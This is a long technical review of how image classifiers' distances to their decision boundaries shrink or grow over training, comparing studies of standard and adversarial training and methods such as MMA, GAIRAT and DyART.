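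This turnover cannot account for the whole decline. Suppose a fifth of the images are misclassified, at an average distance of 0.2, and the rest are correctly classified, at an average distance of 1. The overall average is then 0.84. If the misclassified share halves and both group averages stay the same, the overall average rises to 0.92. Falling error alone should therefore raise the overall average, but the measured average fell. Mickisch and colleagues also saw a general shift towards smaller distances among the correctly classified images, beyond what the newly correct ones could explain.

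### Adversarial training with half of each batch attacked

Mickisch and colleagues also trained the same network designs with half of the images in every batch replaced by PGD adversarial examples. On Fashion-MNIST, the average distance again jumped in the first epoch, but then stayed high, with a slight decline that began later than in standard training. On MNIST, the trend turned slightly upward, and the average ℓ₂ distance was nearly twice as large as after standard training, even though the training attack was limited in the ℓ∞ norm rather than the ℓ₂ norm.

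Misclassified images still moved closer to the boundary in the adversarially trained Fashion-MNIST network. The overall average distance did not fall because the distances of the correctly classified images stayed level or grew.

Mickisch and colleagues take the difference between the two kinds of training as evidence against the explanation that distances shrink because the networks are too small to be both accurate and robust, since a network of the same design can keep its distances large when trained adversarially. This rules out a lack of capacity only if the adversarially trained network is also about as accurate as the other one. If it is less accurate, limited capacity could still be forcing a trade-off between accuracy and robustness.

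### A joint decline is not robust overfitting

Overfitting usually means that a model improves on its training data while getting worse on new data. In both groups' experiments, the average distance shrank on training and test images alike while test error was falling or flat. Rice and colleagues found a different pattern in adversarial training.

| | Shrinking distances | Robust overfitting |
|---|---|---|
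| Training | Standard | Adversarial |
| Quantity measured | Average distance to the boundary | Robust error at a fixed radius |
| Trend on training images | Gets worse | Improves |
| Trend on test images | Gets worse | Gets worse |
| Standard test error | Falls or levels off | Falls slightly on CIFAR-10 |

Robust overfitting and shrinking margins differ in how they affect the training images. Memorising individual training images might explain robust overfitting, but it does not by itself explain why those same images should end up closer to the decision boundary.

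The mild trends that Mickisch and colleagues saw in adversarial training are compatible with the learning curves of Rice and colleagues. Mickisch and colleagues attacked only half of each batch, trained on easier images and tracked average distances, which can hold steady while robust accuracy at a given radius falls.

Some measurements show opposite trends on training and test images. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) measured the size of the loss gradient with respect to the input, which indicates how much a small perturbation can raise the loss. In convolutional networks trained on enlarged CIFAR-10 images, this gradient shrank on the training images and grew on the test images. Test error fell throughout, but test loss rose from about epoch 40, and the damage from attacks followed the loss.

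However, growing weights can widen the gap between the loss gradients at training and test images without changing any image's distance to the decision boundary. For a linear classifier with two classes, the gradient of the logistic loss with respect to the input has norm ‖w‖/(1 + eᵐ), where m is the output margin. Take w = (3, 4), a correctly classified training image with m = 10 and a misclassified test image with m = −1. Doubling the weights leaves the boundary where it was, but the gradient norm falls from about 0.0002 to 0.00000002 at the training image and rises from 3.7 to 8.8 at the test image.

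Margins can also shrink alongside ordinary overfitting. *Rethinking Breiman's Dilemma in Neural Networks* (2018) studied a convolutional network whose smallest output margins, corrected for scale, grew throughout training. The largest began to shrink around epoch 10, when overfitting also began. Wu and Yu found a similar pattern, but their test error never rose, so a fall in the larger margins is not enough to tell whether a network is overfitting.

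### How reliable the DeepFool distances are

The decline could be a measurement error if DeepFool overestimated the early distances more than the later ones. However, one known weakness of gradient-based attacks can make the later distances look too large, which hides part of a decline. Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko (2026), in *Understanding the Geometry of Deep Learning with Decision Boundary Volume*, trained networks well past their best test loss and found that the gradients at many points far from the boundary became vanishingly small, so the single-step attack FGSM often failed. They saw this mainly at points away from the training data, so it may matter less for real images.

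The measured distances also depend on which scores DeepFool uses. Mickisch and colleagues describe it as linearising the class probabilities, which flatten out as a network grows confident. With two classes and output margin m, the first step then has length sinh(m)/‖∇m‖, compared with m/‖∇m‖ when DeepFool uses the raw scores. At m = 5 the step is about 15 times too long. If their code used probabilities, the measured distances would tend to grow with confidence, and the true decline would be steeper than they plotted.

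The way Mickisch and colleagues handled failed attacks could bias their result in either direction. When DeepFool found no adversarial example, they added random noise to the image and tried again until it succeeded. The noise makes the perturbation longer than necessary, and the paper does not report how often they retried. The retries would exaggerate the decline in distance if most failures came in the early epochs, and conceal some of it if most came late.

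The averages also include misclassified images, for which a short distance means that a small change might correct the mistake, so they are not a pure measure of robustness. The separate curves for correctly classified images partly solve this problem, although the set of correct images changes from epoch to epoch.

The paper is also unfinished. Its abstract lists CIFAR-10 among the datasets, but according to a notice at the end, the CIFAR-10 results and details of the networks will appear in a later version. The evidence for CIFAR-10 therefore comes from Wu and Yu, whose estimates are less certain. Still, the two groups found the same trend using methods with different weaknesses, and the zeros-and-ones experiment involved no estimation.

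Mickisch and colleagues asked for checks with stronger attacks and with formal verification, but nobody appears to have repeated the epoch-by-epoch measurements with either. *Not So Robust After All* (2023) used DeepFool on larger networks, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, but only after training had ended. In a ResNet-18 adversarially trained in the ℓ∞ norm, the mean distance to the decision boundary was smaller than the radius used in training, so many images must have been closer to the boundary than training was meant to allow.

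### Indirect signs of growing sensitivity

Benz, Zhang and Kweon (2020), in *Batch Normalization Increases Adversarial Vulnerability and Decreases Adversarial Transferability*, tracked a related quantity, the similarity between the direction of the loss gradient at an image and its direction after a little noise is added to the image. A similarity of 1 means the direction does not change. In a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the similarity fell during standard training but stayed near 1 during adversarial training. It measures how straight the loss surface is, which is only loosely related to distance. In two-class logistic regression it is always 1, so it would not have shown the decline that Wu and Yu measured.

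Benz and colleagues suggest that networks learn robust features first, meaning patterns that stay useful under small perturbations, and fragile ones later. To test this, they built images whose robust features pointed to one class and whose fragile features pointed to another. The network's agreement with the robust features peaked at around 80% within a few epochs and then fell sharply, while its agreement with the fragile features rose slowly and eventually overtook it. This happened only with batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's activations using the statistics of each batch. Without it, the network relied on the robust features throughout.

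They also found that adversarial examples made with a partly trained network fool other networks more often, and suggested that the robust features learned early are the reason. *Going Further* (2023) disputes this explanation. Stopping early helped about equally whether the network had trained on robust or fragile features, so the order of learning cannot be the reason. The objection does not affect the gradient measurements or the experiment with conflicting features.

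*Understanding (Non-)Robust Feature Disentanglement* (2020) found a weaker trend. The success rate of ℓ∞ PGD attacks rose slightly while the network's accuracy climbed from 60% to 80%, then fluctuated around a constant level. This fits the steep early fall in distances but doesn't support a continued decline. However, such a decline might not show up in the success rate at a single radius.

### Training time in graph networks

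Ennadir, Lutzeyer and colleagues (2025), in *If You Want to Be Robust, Be Wary of Initialization*, tried to link vulnerability to training time mathematically. They mainly studied graph neural networks, which classify linked items, such as papers connected by citations, by combining each item's features with those of its neighbours. They also give a version for ordinary networks. After t epochs, a perturbation of size at most ε changes the scores by no more than

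γ = ε · ∏ᵢ (2ᵗ‖W₀⁽ⁱ⁾‖ + 2ᵗ⁺¹‖W*⁽ⁱ⁾‖)

where the product runs over the layers, W₀⁽ⁱ⁾ is a layer's initial weight matrix and W*⁽ⁱ⁾ is the optimum that gradient descent approaches.

The proof assumes that the gradient of the training loss is never larger than β‖W − W*‖ for some constant β, and that the learning rate η is at most 1/β. One step of gradient descent can then lengthen the weights by at most ‖W − W*‖, so

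‖W_{t+1}‖ ≤ 2‖W_t‖ + ‖W*‖

Repeating the step t times produces the powers of two. The product of the resulting limits across layers bounds how much the network can amplify a perturbation.

An upper bound can grow while the quantity it bounds does not, so the growing bound does not prove that longer training makes a network more vulnerable, although Ennadir and colleagues read it that way. The factor 2ᵗ is about 10⁹⁰ after 300 epochs. They note that (1 + ηβ)ᵗ can replace 2ᵗ and is roughly 1 + tηβ for a small learning rate η. This approximation fails in long runs. With η = 0.01, β = 1 and 300 epochs, the exact factor is about 20 and the linear approximation gives 4.

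More importantly, the proof allows the weights to move in the worst direction at every step, although it also assumes that they approach W*. If they do, their size levels off and the network's sensitivity stops growing. Ennadir and colleagues show this for strongly convex losses, whose upward curvature never falls below some fixed positive amount. For these losses, the influence of the initial weights fades with t and the bound shrinks. However, the losses of deep networks are generally not convex. Even if sensitivity does increase, the boundary need not move closer, because the output margins may grow just as fast.

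Their experiments are better evidence than the bound. They trained a two-layer graph network on Cora and CiteSeer, two collections of about 3,000 linked papers each, and repeated every experiment ten times. At each epoch they measured test accuracy with and without attacks on the graph. Accuracy on the unmodified graph rose to a plateau, while accuracy under attack rose and then declined, so the gap between the two widened late in training.

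These runs extend the finding beyond images, since standard training again reduced robustness while ordinary test accuracy held steady. But adding or removing links is a different kind of perturbation from slightly changing pixel values. Ennadir and colleagues also report accuracy under attack only for test nodes, so it is unclear whether robustness fell on both the training and test sets, as in the image experiments, or only on the test set.

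## Measurements that find robustness growing with longer training

Several groups kept training networks long after the networks had fit the training data and found that robustness increased. They all used standard training, so their results are evidence about shrinking distances, not about robust overfitting.

### Ten thousand epochs on MNIST

Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, proved that the normalised margin of a homogeneous network tends to grow once the network fits its training data. They then tested whether a network becomes more robust as its margin grows. They trained a network with two convolutional and two fully connected layers on MNIST, using bias terms only in the first layer to keep the network homogeneous.

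With a constant learning rate the normalised margin grows very slowly, because the gradient shrinks along with the loss. Lyu and Li compensated by dividing the learning rate by the loss:

η(t) = α(t) / L(t − 1)

where L(t − 1) is the average training loss at the end of the previous epoch. When the loss fell during an epoch, they multiplied α by 1.149 for the next one. When it didn't, they divided α by 1.072 and repeated the epoch. The loss eventually reached about 10⁻⁸⁸², far below the smallest positive number that 64-bit arithmetic can represent, so their code worked with the ratio of each loss to the previous one.

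They compared the network at five points in training. It classified every training image correctly at all five.

| Model | Epoch | Training loss | Normalised margin | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38 | 10⁻¹⁰ | 5.65 × 10⁻⁵ | 99.3 |
| 2 | 75 | 10⁻¹⁵ | 9.50 × 10⁻⁵ | 99.3 |
| 3 | 107 | 10⁻²⁰ | 1.30 × 10⁻⁴ | 99.3 |
| 4 | 935 | 10⁻¹²⁰ | 4.61 × 10⁻⁴ | 99.2 |
| 5 | 10,000 | 10⁻⁸⁸² | 1.18 × 10⁻³ | 99.1 |

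The normalised margin in the table is the smallest output margin divided by the product of the layers' weight norms. This definition differs slightly from the earlier one, but it also removes the effect of scale.

Lyu and Li measured robustness with the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest ℓ₂ perturbation that changes a prediction. On the training images, robust accuracy improved from model 1 to model 4 at every radius they plotted. Model 5 was better still at radii below about 0.3, but at some larger radii it had little or no advantage over models 2 to 4. On the test images, the five models were almost indistinguishable below a radius of about 0.2. Above that radius, robust accuracy again improved from model 1 to model 4, and model 5 was always clearly better than model 1.

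Longer training therefore made this network more robust on both training and test images, though it also led to about 20 more errors on the 10,000 unmodified test images. The distances grew more slowly than the normalised margin, which rose 21-fold overall. Between models 4 and 5, the margin rose 2.6-fold, but robust accuracy at the larger radii changed little. This is consistent with the theory, because the guaranteed distance is the normalised margin divided by the network's Lipschitz constant, normalised in the same way. Lyu and Li suggest that changes in the local value of this constant explain the difference, and that training for longer while limiting the constant might improve robustness. They found that the normalised margin also grew in a larger network on CIFAR-10, but they measured robustness only on MNIST.

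### Distances after zero training error

Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, found that robustness grew with longer training. They measured it with DeepFool, the method Mickisch and colleagues had used to find a decline. They trained three kinds of deep convolutional network (VGG, ResNet and DenseNet) on seven datasets, including MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, for 300 or 350 epochs with two tenfold drops in the learning rate. For each of the 21 combinations of network and dataset, they estimated the distance to the decision boundary for 100 test images, divided each distance by the length of the image vector and averaged the results.

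This average rose during training, and most of the rise came after the network had fitted almost all of its training images. Between that point and the last epoch, the median gain across the 21 combinations was 0.0252 and the mean was 0.2452. A few combinations must have had very large gains for the mean to be so far above the median. A gain of 0.2452 is about a quarter of the length of the image vector, which is hard to reconcile with the tiny perturbations that usually fool such networks. DeepFool may have overestimated some of the late distances, as it tends to do in confident networks when it linearises class probabilities instead of raw scores.

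Papyan and colleagues link the gains to neural collapse, a pattern that emerges late in training. In the last hidden layer, the activations of all images in a class converge to a single point, and the points for different classes spread as far apart as possible. This leaves a wide gap between classes in that layer, but how much an image must change to cross the gap also depends on how strongly the earlier layers amplify small changes. Neural collapse alone therefore does not guarantee robustness.

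### Delayed robustness

A network sometimes starts to classify test examples correctly only long after it has fitted its training data, a delay known as grokking. Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024), in *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*, report a similar delay, which they call delayed robustness. In their experiments, accuracy under PGD attacks rose long after ordinary test accuracy had levelled off.

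They observed it in a fully connected network on MNIST, convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. They also saw it in a small language model trained on Shakespeare, where they perturbed the vectors that represent text characters. All the networks used the Adam optimiser and no batch normalisation. The attacks had ℓ∞ radii from 0.03 to 0.20 and took 10 steps, or 100 on MNIST.

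The rise began after about 10,000 weight updates in both the MNIST network and the ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, but that many updates took far more epochs for the MNIST network. It trained on only 1,000 images in batches of 200, so 10,000 updates took 2,000 epochs. For the ResNet-18, 10,000 updates take about 13 epochs at a batch size of 64, the smaller of the two sizes that Humayun and colleagues compared.

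After 200,000 updates, the ResNet-18 was almost as accurate under attack as on unmodified images. This is surprising because the attack radius of 0.03 is close to 8/255, where networks given standard training usually have almost no robust accuracy. A weak attack could explain much of the measured robustness, because the loss of a very confident network is so close to zero that rounding errors can leave PGD without a useful direction. Humayun and colleagues report that accuracy under AutoAttack also rose late in training, which supports the direction of the trend but not necessarily its size.

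### Migrating linear regions

Humayun and colleagues explain delayed robustness by the way a ReLU network divides its input space into regions. Within each region, no unit switches between active and inactive, so the network is exactly linear. To estimate how densely these regions are packed around an image, they place points a short distance from it in 25 random perpendicular directions and their opposites. They then count the units that are active at some of these points and inactive at others, and call this count local complexity.

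In most of Humayun and colleagues' runs, local complexity around the data first fell, then rose until the network had fitted its training images, and then fell again. The second fall always came before the rise in robustness. Plots of two-dimensional slices through the input space show that the region boundaries gathered around the decision boundary. In one MNIST network, two patches of a slice near the decision boundary contained 123,156 and 88,362 regions, while two patches of the same size farther away contained about 33,000 and 32,000. They argue that this movement leaves the network smooth around the data and lets its output change sharply only at the decision boundary.

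Delayed robustness appeared earlier with larger batches, larger networks and more training data. Random labels delayed the migration of the regions, and weight decay had mixed effects. Batch normalisation prevented delayed robustness or greatly postponed it. Humayun and colleagues attribute this to its tendency to pull region boundaries towards the training data. They have no theory of why the regions migrate so late, and they tested only the Adam optimiser.

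Patel and Montúfar (2024), in *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks*, supply part of the missing theory. They define local complexity as the expected density of region boundaries around the data when random noise shifts the network's offset terms, and prove that this density bounds the network's total variation, a measure of how steeply the output changes around the data. In their experiments, both quantities fell late in training while robustness rose, although they note that the bound may not fully explain why the two fall together.

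However, having fewer linear regions around an image does not imply a greater distance to the decision boundary. A linear classifier has a single linear region throughout training, so its local complexity is always zero, yet Wu and Yu found that its average distance to the boundary fell. Total variation alone does not determine this distance either, because the distance also depends on the output margin.

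### Massive activations

Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, propose a mechanism for the migration that involves massive activations, a few values inside a network that grow orders of magnitude larger than the rest. Researchers first described them in large language models, but Fahradyan and colleagues also found them in a fully connected network on MNIST, a ResNet-18 and vision transformers. As these activations grew during training, local complexity fell and robustness rose.

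The argument depends on the distance between a layer's input h and the surface where one of its units switches on or off, which is |w·h + b|/‖w‖. For a unit with w = (0.6, 0.8) and b = 0, the distance is 0.2 at h = (1, −1) but rises to 59.2 if the first coordinate grows to 100. Fahradyan and colleagues prove that a sufficiently large activation keeps h away from the switching surfaces of every unit if it dominates the other coordinates and each unit gives it enough weight. The proof covers fully connected networks with residual connections, which add each layer's input to its output, but not attention or normalisation layers.

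They also set the largest activations in trained networks to zero and measured how many predictions stayed the same under attack. As a control, they zeroed the same number of randomly chosen activations. Pythia 160M is a small language model.

| Network | Accuracy, intact (%) | Accuracy, largest zeroed (%) | Unchanged under attack, intact (%) | Unchanged, largest zeroed (%) | Unchanged, random zeroed (%) |
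|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, CIFAR-10 | 71.9 | 59.4 | 39.8 | 21.9 | 38.8 |
| GPT, Shakespeare | 63.5 | 26.0 | 59.4 | 2.0 | 57.3 |
| Pythia 160M | 41.2 | 21.1 | 6.6 | 1.0 | 6.1 |

Zeroing the largest activations raised local complexity in all three networks. This shows that the trained networks depend on their massive activations for stability, but not that the activations work by moving region boundaries. Transformers rescale each layer's input by its overall spread, so removing one huge value enlarges all the others, along with any perturbation they carry. Zeroing the activations also reduced ordinary accuracy, so some of the lost stability may come from general damage to the network.

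The robustness measurements are more reliable than those of Humayun and colleagues because they used AutoAttack throughout, though with only ten steps for its gradient-based attacks. The radii were much smaller, however. For the ResNet-18 and the vision transformers, the radius was 0.0025, which is less than one step in pixel value in a standard image file and a twelfth of the smallest radius in the earlier study. On MNIST it was 0.03. The late rise in robustness therefore appears under a stronger attack, but on CIFAR-10 and Imagenette only for very small perturbations.

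In the larger Pythia 1.4B, robustness to perturbed word vectors rose relatively early in training. Fahradyan and colleagues suspect that the model's much larger training set removed the delay, which is consistent with the earlier finding that robustness rises sooner with more data.

### Comparing the studies that find decline and growth

The table lists these studies alongside the two that found that distances shrank. "Share" means the proportion of examples that survive an attack of a given radius.

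| Study | Trend | Part of training | Statistic | Networks | Learning rate | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and Yu, zeros and ones | Falls | Continues past zero training error | Average | Linear | Constant | Exact formula |
| Wu and Yu, networks | Falls in three of four | Epochs 1 to 200 | Average | One hidden layer, small convolutional | 0.01 | Sampled slopes |
| Mickisch and colleagues | Falls | First 40 epochs, some runs longer | Average | Small convolutional, fully connected | Not stated | DeepFool |
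| Papyan and colleagues | Rises | Mostly after zero training error, up to epoch 350 | Average | Deep convolutional | Two tenfold drops | DeepFool |
| Lyu and Li | Rises | Epochs 38 to 10,000 | Share | Small convolutional | Grows as the loss falls | Carlini–Wagner |
| Humayun and colleagues | Rises | After test accuracy levels off | Share | Several, without batch normalisation | Adam | PGD, some AutoAttack |
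| Fahradyan and colleagues | Rises | Mostly late | Share | Several, including transformers | Adam | AutoAttack |

The results of Mickisch and colleagues and of Lyu and Li can both hold if distances fall early in training and rise later. The main plots of Mickisch and colleagues end at epoch 40, while Lyu and Li took their first measurement at epoch 38, when the loss was already 10⁻¹⁰. But the phase of training does not explain why Mickisch and colleagues' results differ from those of Papyan and colleagues. Mickisch and colleagues found that the average distance of an MNIST network still fell slightly at almost zero error, while the deeper networks in Papyan and colleagues' study gained distance after fitting the data.

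The choice of statistic matters too, because the share of images beyond a given radius can rise while the average distance falls. This could have happened between Lyu and Li's models 4 and 5, where robustness on the training images improved mainly at small radii. But from model 1 to model 4, robust accuracy on the training images rose at every plotted radius. The area under that curve is the average distance, so the average over this range rose as well. Papyan and colleagues measured an average directly.

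Architecture may explain some of the remaining difference. A linear classifier can only rotate a single flat boundary, whereas a deep network can reshape its boundary around different groups of images. Of Wu and Yu's six models, the small convolutional network on MNIST was the only one in which the average did not clearly fall, and it is the most similar to Lyu and Li's network. Humayun and colleagues found that batch normalisation suppresses delayed robustness, but Papyan and colleagues found growing distances to the boundary in networks that used it. The difference in measures might explain this, since the average distance can grow while most images stay within 0.03 of the boundary.

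Lyu and Li's learning-rate schedule needs far fewer epochs than ordinary training to reach the same normalised margin. With a constant rate of 0.01, the margin reached only about 1.8 × 10⁻⁴ after 10,000 epochs, while their schedule passed that value between epochs 107 and 935. A network trained in the usual way for a few hundred epochs may therefore not reach the stage where they saw most of the growth.

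An attack that fails more often as a network grows confident can hide part of a decline in robustness or create a false rise, so the studies that find growth are more exposed to this error than those that find decline. Lyu and Li's result is less vulnerable than one based on PGD, because the Carlini–Wagner attack uses the network's scores instead of the vanishing loss, and the curves kept their shape and order when Lyu and Li varied the attack's settings.

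Two disagreements remain after these comparisons. First, the average distance measured with DeepFool fell in one study and rose in another on some of the same datasets, and no single difference between the studies clearly explains why. Second, in the linear model that distinguishes zeros from ones, the average distance kept falling after training error had reached zero. That distance was calculated with an exact formula, so a failed attack cannot explain the fall. More training probably would not reverse the fall, because the weights approach a fixed direction and the average distance approaches its value for that direction. Longer training therefore does not increase the average distance in every model, even if it does in some deep networks.

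### An experiment that could settle the matter

The decisive experiment would train a small convolutional network on MNIST for 10,000 epochs, measuring the same training and test images from initialisation onwards. It would include separate runs with a constant learning rate and with Lyu and Li's schedule, each with and without batch normalisation. At each checkpoint, researchers would run DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack on the raw scores and use formal verification to compute exact distances for as many images as possible. They would report the full distribution of distances, including the minimum and the average.

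If the exact average fell in the early epochs and rose later, the phase of training would explain most of the conflict. If the exact average kept falling while the attack-based estimates rose, the late gains would be a measurement error. If the minimum rose while the average fell, the network would be behaving like the linear model. Comparing the runs with and without batch normalisation would show whether the architecture determines which trend appears.

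## How the boundary moves around individual examples in adversarial training

Xu, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness*, measured whether one weight update in adversarial training moves the decision boundary towards or away from each training image. Learning curves and average distances don't show this. The boundary moved towards more than a quarter of the images that were already vulnerable.

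### The speed of the boundary

Let x̂(t) be the boundary point nearest to an example x at time t, and suppose that the weights θ(t) change smoothly. Xu and colleagues define the speed of the boundary relative to x as the rate at which the input margin grows:

s(x, t) = d/dt ‖x̂(t) − x‖

To find the speed without locating the nearest point twice, before and after an update, they derived a formula. Write φ(x, θ) for the output margin, which is zero on the boundary. Because x̂(t) stays on the boundary as the weights change, φ(x̂(t), θ(t)) is always zero, and so is its derivative:

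∇ₓφ · x̂′ + ∇_θφ · θ′ = 0

Both gradients are those at x̂. The equation means that the effect of moving the point cancels the effect of changing the weights.

In the ℓ₂ norm, the shortest line from x to the boundary meets it at a right angle. The output margin falls from a positive value at x to zero at x̂, so the line points in the direction −∇ₓφ/‖∇ₓφ‖. The speed is the part of x̂′ that lies along this direction:

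s = −∇ₓφ · x̂′ / ‖∇ₓφ‖ = ∇_θφ · θ′ / ‖∇ₓφ‖

The last step uses the cancellation above. For the ℓ∞ norm, the divisor is the sum of the absolute values of ∇ₓφ.

The speed is positive if the update raises the output margin at the old boundary point, because the network now classifies that point correctly and the boundary has moved farther from x. The speed is negative if the update lowers the output margin there, because the point is now on the wrong side and the boundary has moved closer.

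### Why one update can move the boundary both ways

For a linear classifier with weights w = (3, 4), the positive examples A = (2, 1) and B = (−1, 2) lie at distances 2 and 1 from the boundary. A gradient step on the logistic loss of A adds a small multiple of A to the weights. Adding 0.1 × (2, 1) gives w = (3.2, 4.1), which increases A's distance to 2.02 but reduces B's to 0.96. The boundary is a line through the origin, and rotating it away from A brings it closer to B.

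The examples in a batch also share the network's weights. Each update sums contributions from the whole batch, so the boundary can move closer to an example when the other examples' contributions outweigh its own. Even an example's own contribution may not move the boundary away from it, because adversarial training lowers the loss at the point the attack found, which is usually not the nearest boundary point.

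Xu and colleagues took two partly trained ResNet-18 networks, one with standard training and 0% robust accuracy, the other with adversarial training and 42% robust accuracy. They ran one update of adversarial training on each, using a batch of CIFAR-10 training images and PGD with an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. Among the correctly classified images within 8/255 of the boundary, the boundary moved closer (a negative speed) to 28.8% in the standard network and 29.4% in the adversarially trained one.

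The nearest boundary points were found with an attack called FAB. Like DeepFool, FAB repeatedly linearises the boundary, but it also keeps pulling the search back towards the original image. It found good solutions for about 85% of the correctly classified images, and the analysis excluded the rest. The points are only locally nearest, so a closer part of the boundary may sometimes have moved differently.

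The boundary still moved away from about 70% of the vulnerable images. It can move toward an image in one update and away again in the next, so these percentages do not show how many images end up closer to the boundary over a whole run.

### Matching the attack radius to each example

Part of the problem is that adversarial training attacks every example with the same radius ε. In *MMA Training*, Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018) analysed updates that improve the worst output margin within that radius. If ε equals the example's distance to the boundary, the point with the worst margin is on the boundary, and improving the margin there increases that distance.

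If ε is smaller than an example's distance to the decision boundary, an adversarial training update raises only a lower bound on that distance. The distance may still shrink, but it stays above ε. If ε is larger than the distance, the update raises an upper bound, which sets no minimum for the distance. Suppose ε is 2, and an example's output margin falls to 0 at distance 1 and to −1 at distance 2. An update could raise the margin at distance 2 to −0.5 while making it reach 0 at distance 0.8 instead of 1. This would reduce the worst-case loss but bring the boundary closer to the example.

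Max-Margin Adversarial (MMA) training stores a separate radius for each example. For a correctly classified example, it runs PGD at the stored radius and then searches along the resulting direction for the point where the prediction changes. The distance to that point becomes the new radius, and training lowers the loss there unless the distance already exceeds a cap. MMA trains on misclassified examples without perturbing them. Ding and colleagues also kept a loss term for unmodified images, because without it the loss surface became so flat that PGD worked less well.

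"MMA Training: Direct Input Space Margin Maximization through Adversarial Training" measured the ℓ₂ distance from 500 random CIFAR-10 training images to the decision boundary after every epoch. In ordinary adversarial training with a radius of 2.5, the average distance grew and some images ended more than 2.5 from the boundary, but 37.8% ended less than 0.05 from it. With MMA training and a distance cap of 3, that share was 20.4%. The paper assigns misclassified images a distance of zero, so both shares may include many of them.

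In the ℓ∞ norm, MMA training with a cap of 32/255 was about as accurate as adversarial training at 8/255 on unmodified images (84.4% vs. 85.1%) and against attacks of radius 8/255 (47.2% vs. 46.5%). It was clearly more accurate against attacks of radius 16/255 (18.9% vs. 12.3%).

The analysis also predicts that adversarial training can fail if it starts with too large a radius. A network that started at 24/255 did no better than guessing among the ten classes. When Ding and colleagues increased the radius gradually from zero over 50 epochs, the network reached 58.4% standard accuracy and 41.1% robust accuracy at 8/255.

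### Giving vulnerable examples more weight

Another approach keeps the radius fixed but changes each example's weight. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2020) argue in *Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training* that more and more training images become hard to attack during adversarial training. They attribute robust overfitting to these images dominating the updates over the few that remain vulnerable.

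Their method, GAIRAT, estimates an example's distance by κ, the number of PGD steps needed to change its prediction, out of a maximum of K. It multiplies the loss of the example by

ω = [1 + tanh(λ + 5(1 − 2κ/K))] / 2

and rescales the weights within each batch. With λ = 0 and K = 10, a misclassified image has a weight of almost 1, an image that flips after five steps has 0.5, and one that survives all ten has about 0.00005.

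On CIFAR-10, GAIRAT's robust accuracy against 20-step PGD fell from 57.8% at its best checkpoint to 53.8% at its last, while plain adversarial training fell from 52.0% to 46.7%. Under PGD with more steps and several random starts, GAIRAT fell from 55.6% to 50.3%, and plain adversarial training fell from 51.3% to 46.1%. GAIRAT was still more robust at both checkpoints under this attack, but it lost about as much accuracy between them as plain adversarial training.

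Even GAIRAT's higher accuracy depended on the attack. PGD follows the gradient of the loss, which changes with the scale of the scores. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, Hitaj, Masi and colleagues (2021) multiplied the scores by ten during the attack. This changes no prediction, but it gave PGD a more useful gradient and reduced GAIRAT's accuracy from 53.8% to 43.9%. Plain adversarial training had 52.6% accuracy against the scaled attack and 46.7% against ordinary PGD, so its lowest result was higher than GAIRAT's. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues themselves acknowledge that GAIRAT does not resist all attacks equally well.

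The step count is also a crude measure of distance. *Probabilistic Margins for Instance Reweighting in Adversarial Training* (2021) replaces it with the margin between predicted class probabilities, which is continuous and does not depend on the attack's path. Xu and colleagues object that a larger margin between outputs does not necessarily mean a larger distance in input space.

Extra weight may also go to images that a network cannot learn to classify robustly. Lee and Chung trained 60 ResNet-18 networks with six methods and found 5,217 CIFAR-10 training images that all 60 failed to learn robustly, even at their best checkpoints. *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2026) proves that, in a simplified data model, adding hard examples to adversarial training raises standard accuracy on hard test examples but lowers robust accuracy on them.

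### Training on the distances themselves

Xu and colleagues designed Dynamics-Aware Robust Training (DyART) to increase the smallest distances first. It builds on a simpler method from 2018 which, as Brooks, Davel and Mouton (2025), in *Does simple trump complex?*, explain, estimates each distance with a single linear step. DyART searches for the boundary over 20 steps and adds a cost for each correctly classified example at distance d:

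h(d) = (1/α)·e^(−αd) if d < r₀, and 0 otherwise

Increasing a small distance lowers this loss more than increasing a larger one by the same amount. When an update can increase one distance only by reducing another, it therefore tends to increase the smaller one. Training also needs the gradient of d with respect to the weights, which the speed formula gives as ∇_θφ/‖∇ₓφ‖, evaluated at the nearest boundary point.

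With the CIFAR-10 settings, α = 3 and r₀ = 16/255, the preference for small distances is mild. The slope of the cost function is 1 at distance zero and still 0.83 just below r₀, then drops to zero at r₀. Ignoring images beyond r₀ may therefore matter more than the shape of the curve below it.

An exact search for the nearest boundary point is too slow for training because each search step has to consider every rival class separately. DyART replaces the highest rival score with a smooth combination of all rival scores that is never lower than the highest. The resulting approximate boundary is never farther from x than the true one, and each search step needs only one gradient. DyART begins with ten epochs of standard training so that enough examples are on the correct side of the boundary.

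In the ResNet-18 with standard training, one DyART update moved the boundary closer to 15.3% of the correctly classified images that were within 4/255 of it, compared with 29.2% for one adversarial training update. Xu and colleagues then ran full training of Wide ResNets on CIFAR-10 and tested them with AutoAttack. In the table, MAIL-TRADES combines TRADES with weights based on probability margins.

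| Method | Standard accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy, 4/255 (%) | 8/255 (%) | 16/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 85.7 | 71.2 | 53.2 | 16.1 |
| TRADES | 82.9 | 70.7 | 54.3 | 21.6 |
| MMA | 83.2 | 64.4 | 44.0 | 13.8 |
| GAIRAT | 86.6 | 64.6 | 38.2 | 7.6 |
| MAIL-TRADES | 84.0 | 69.1 | 50.1 | 17.0 |
| DyART | 85.6 | 71.7 | 54.7 | 20.8 |

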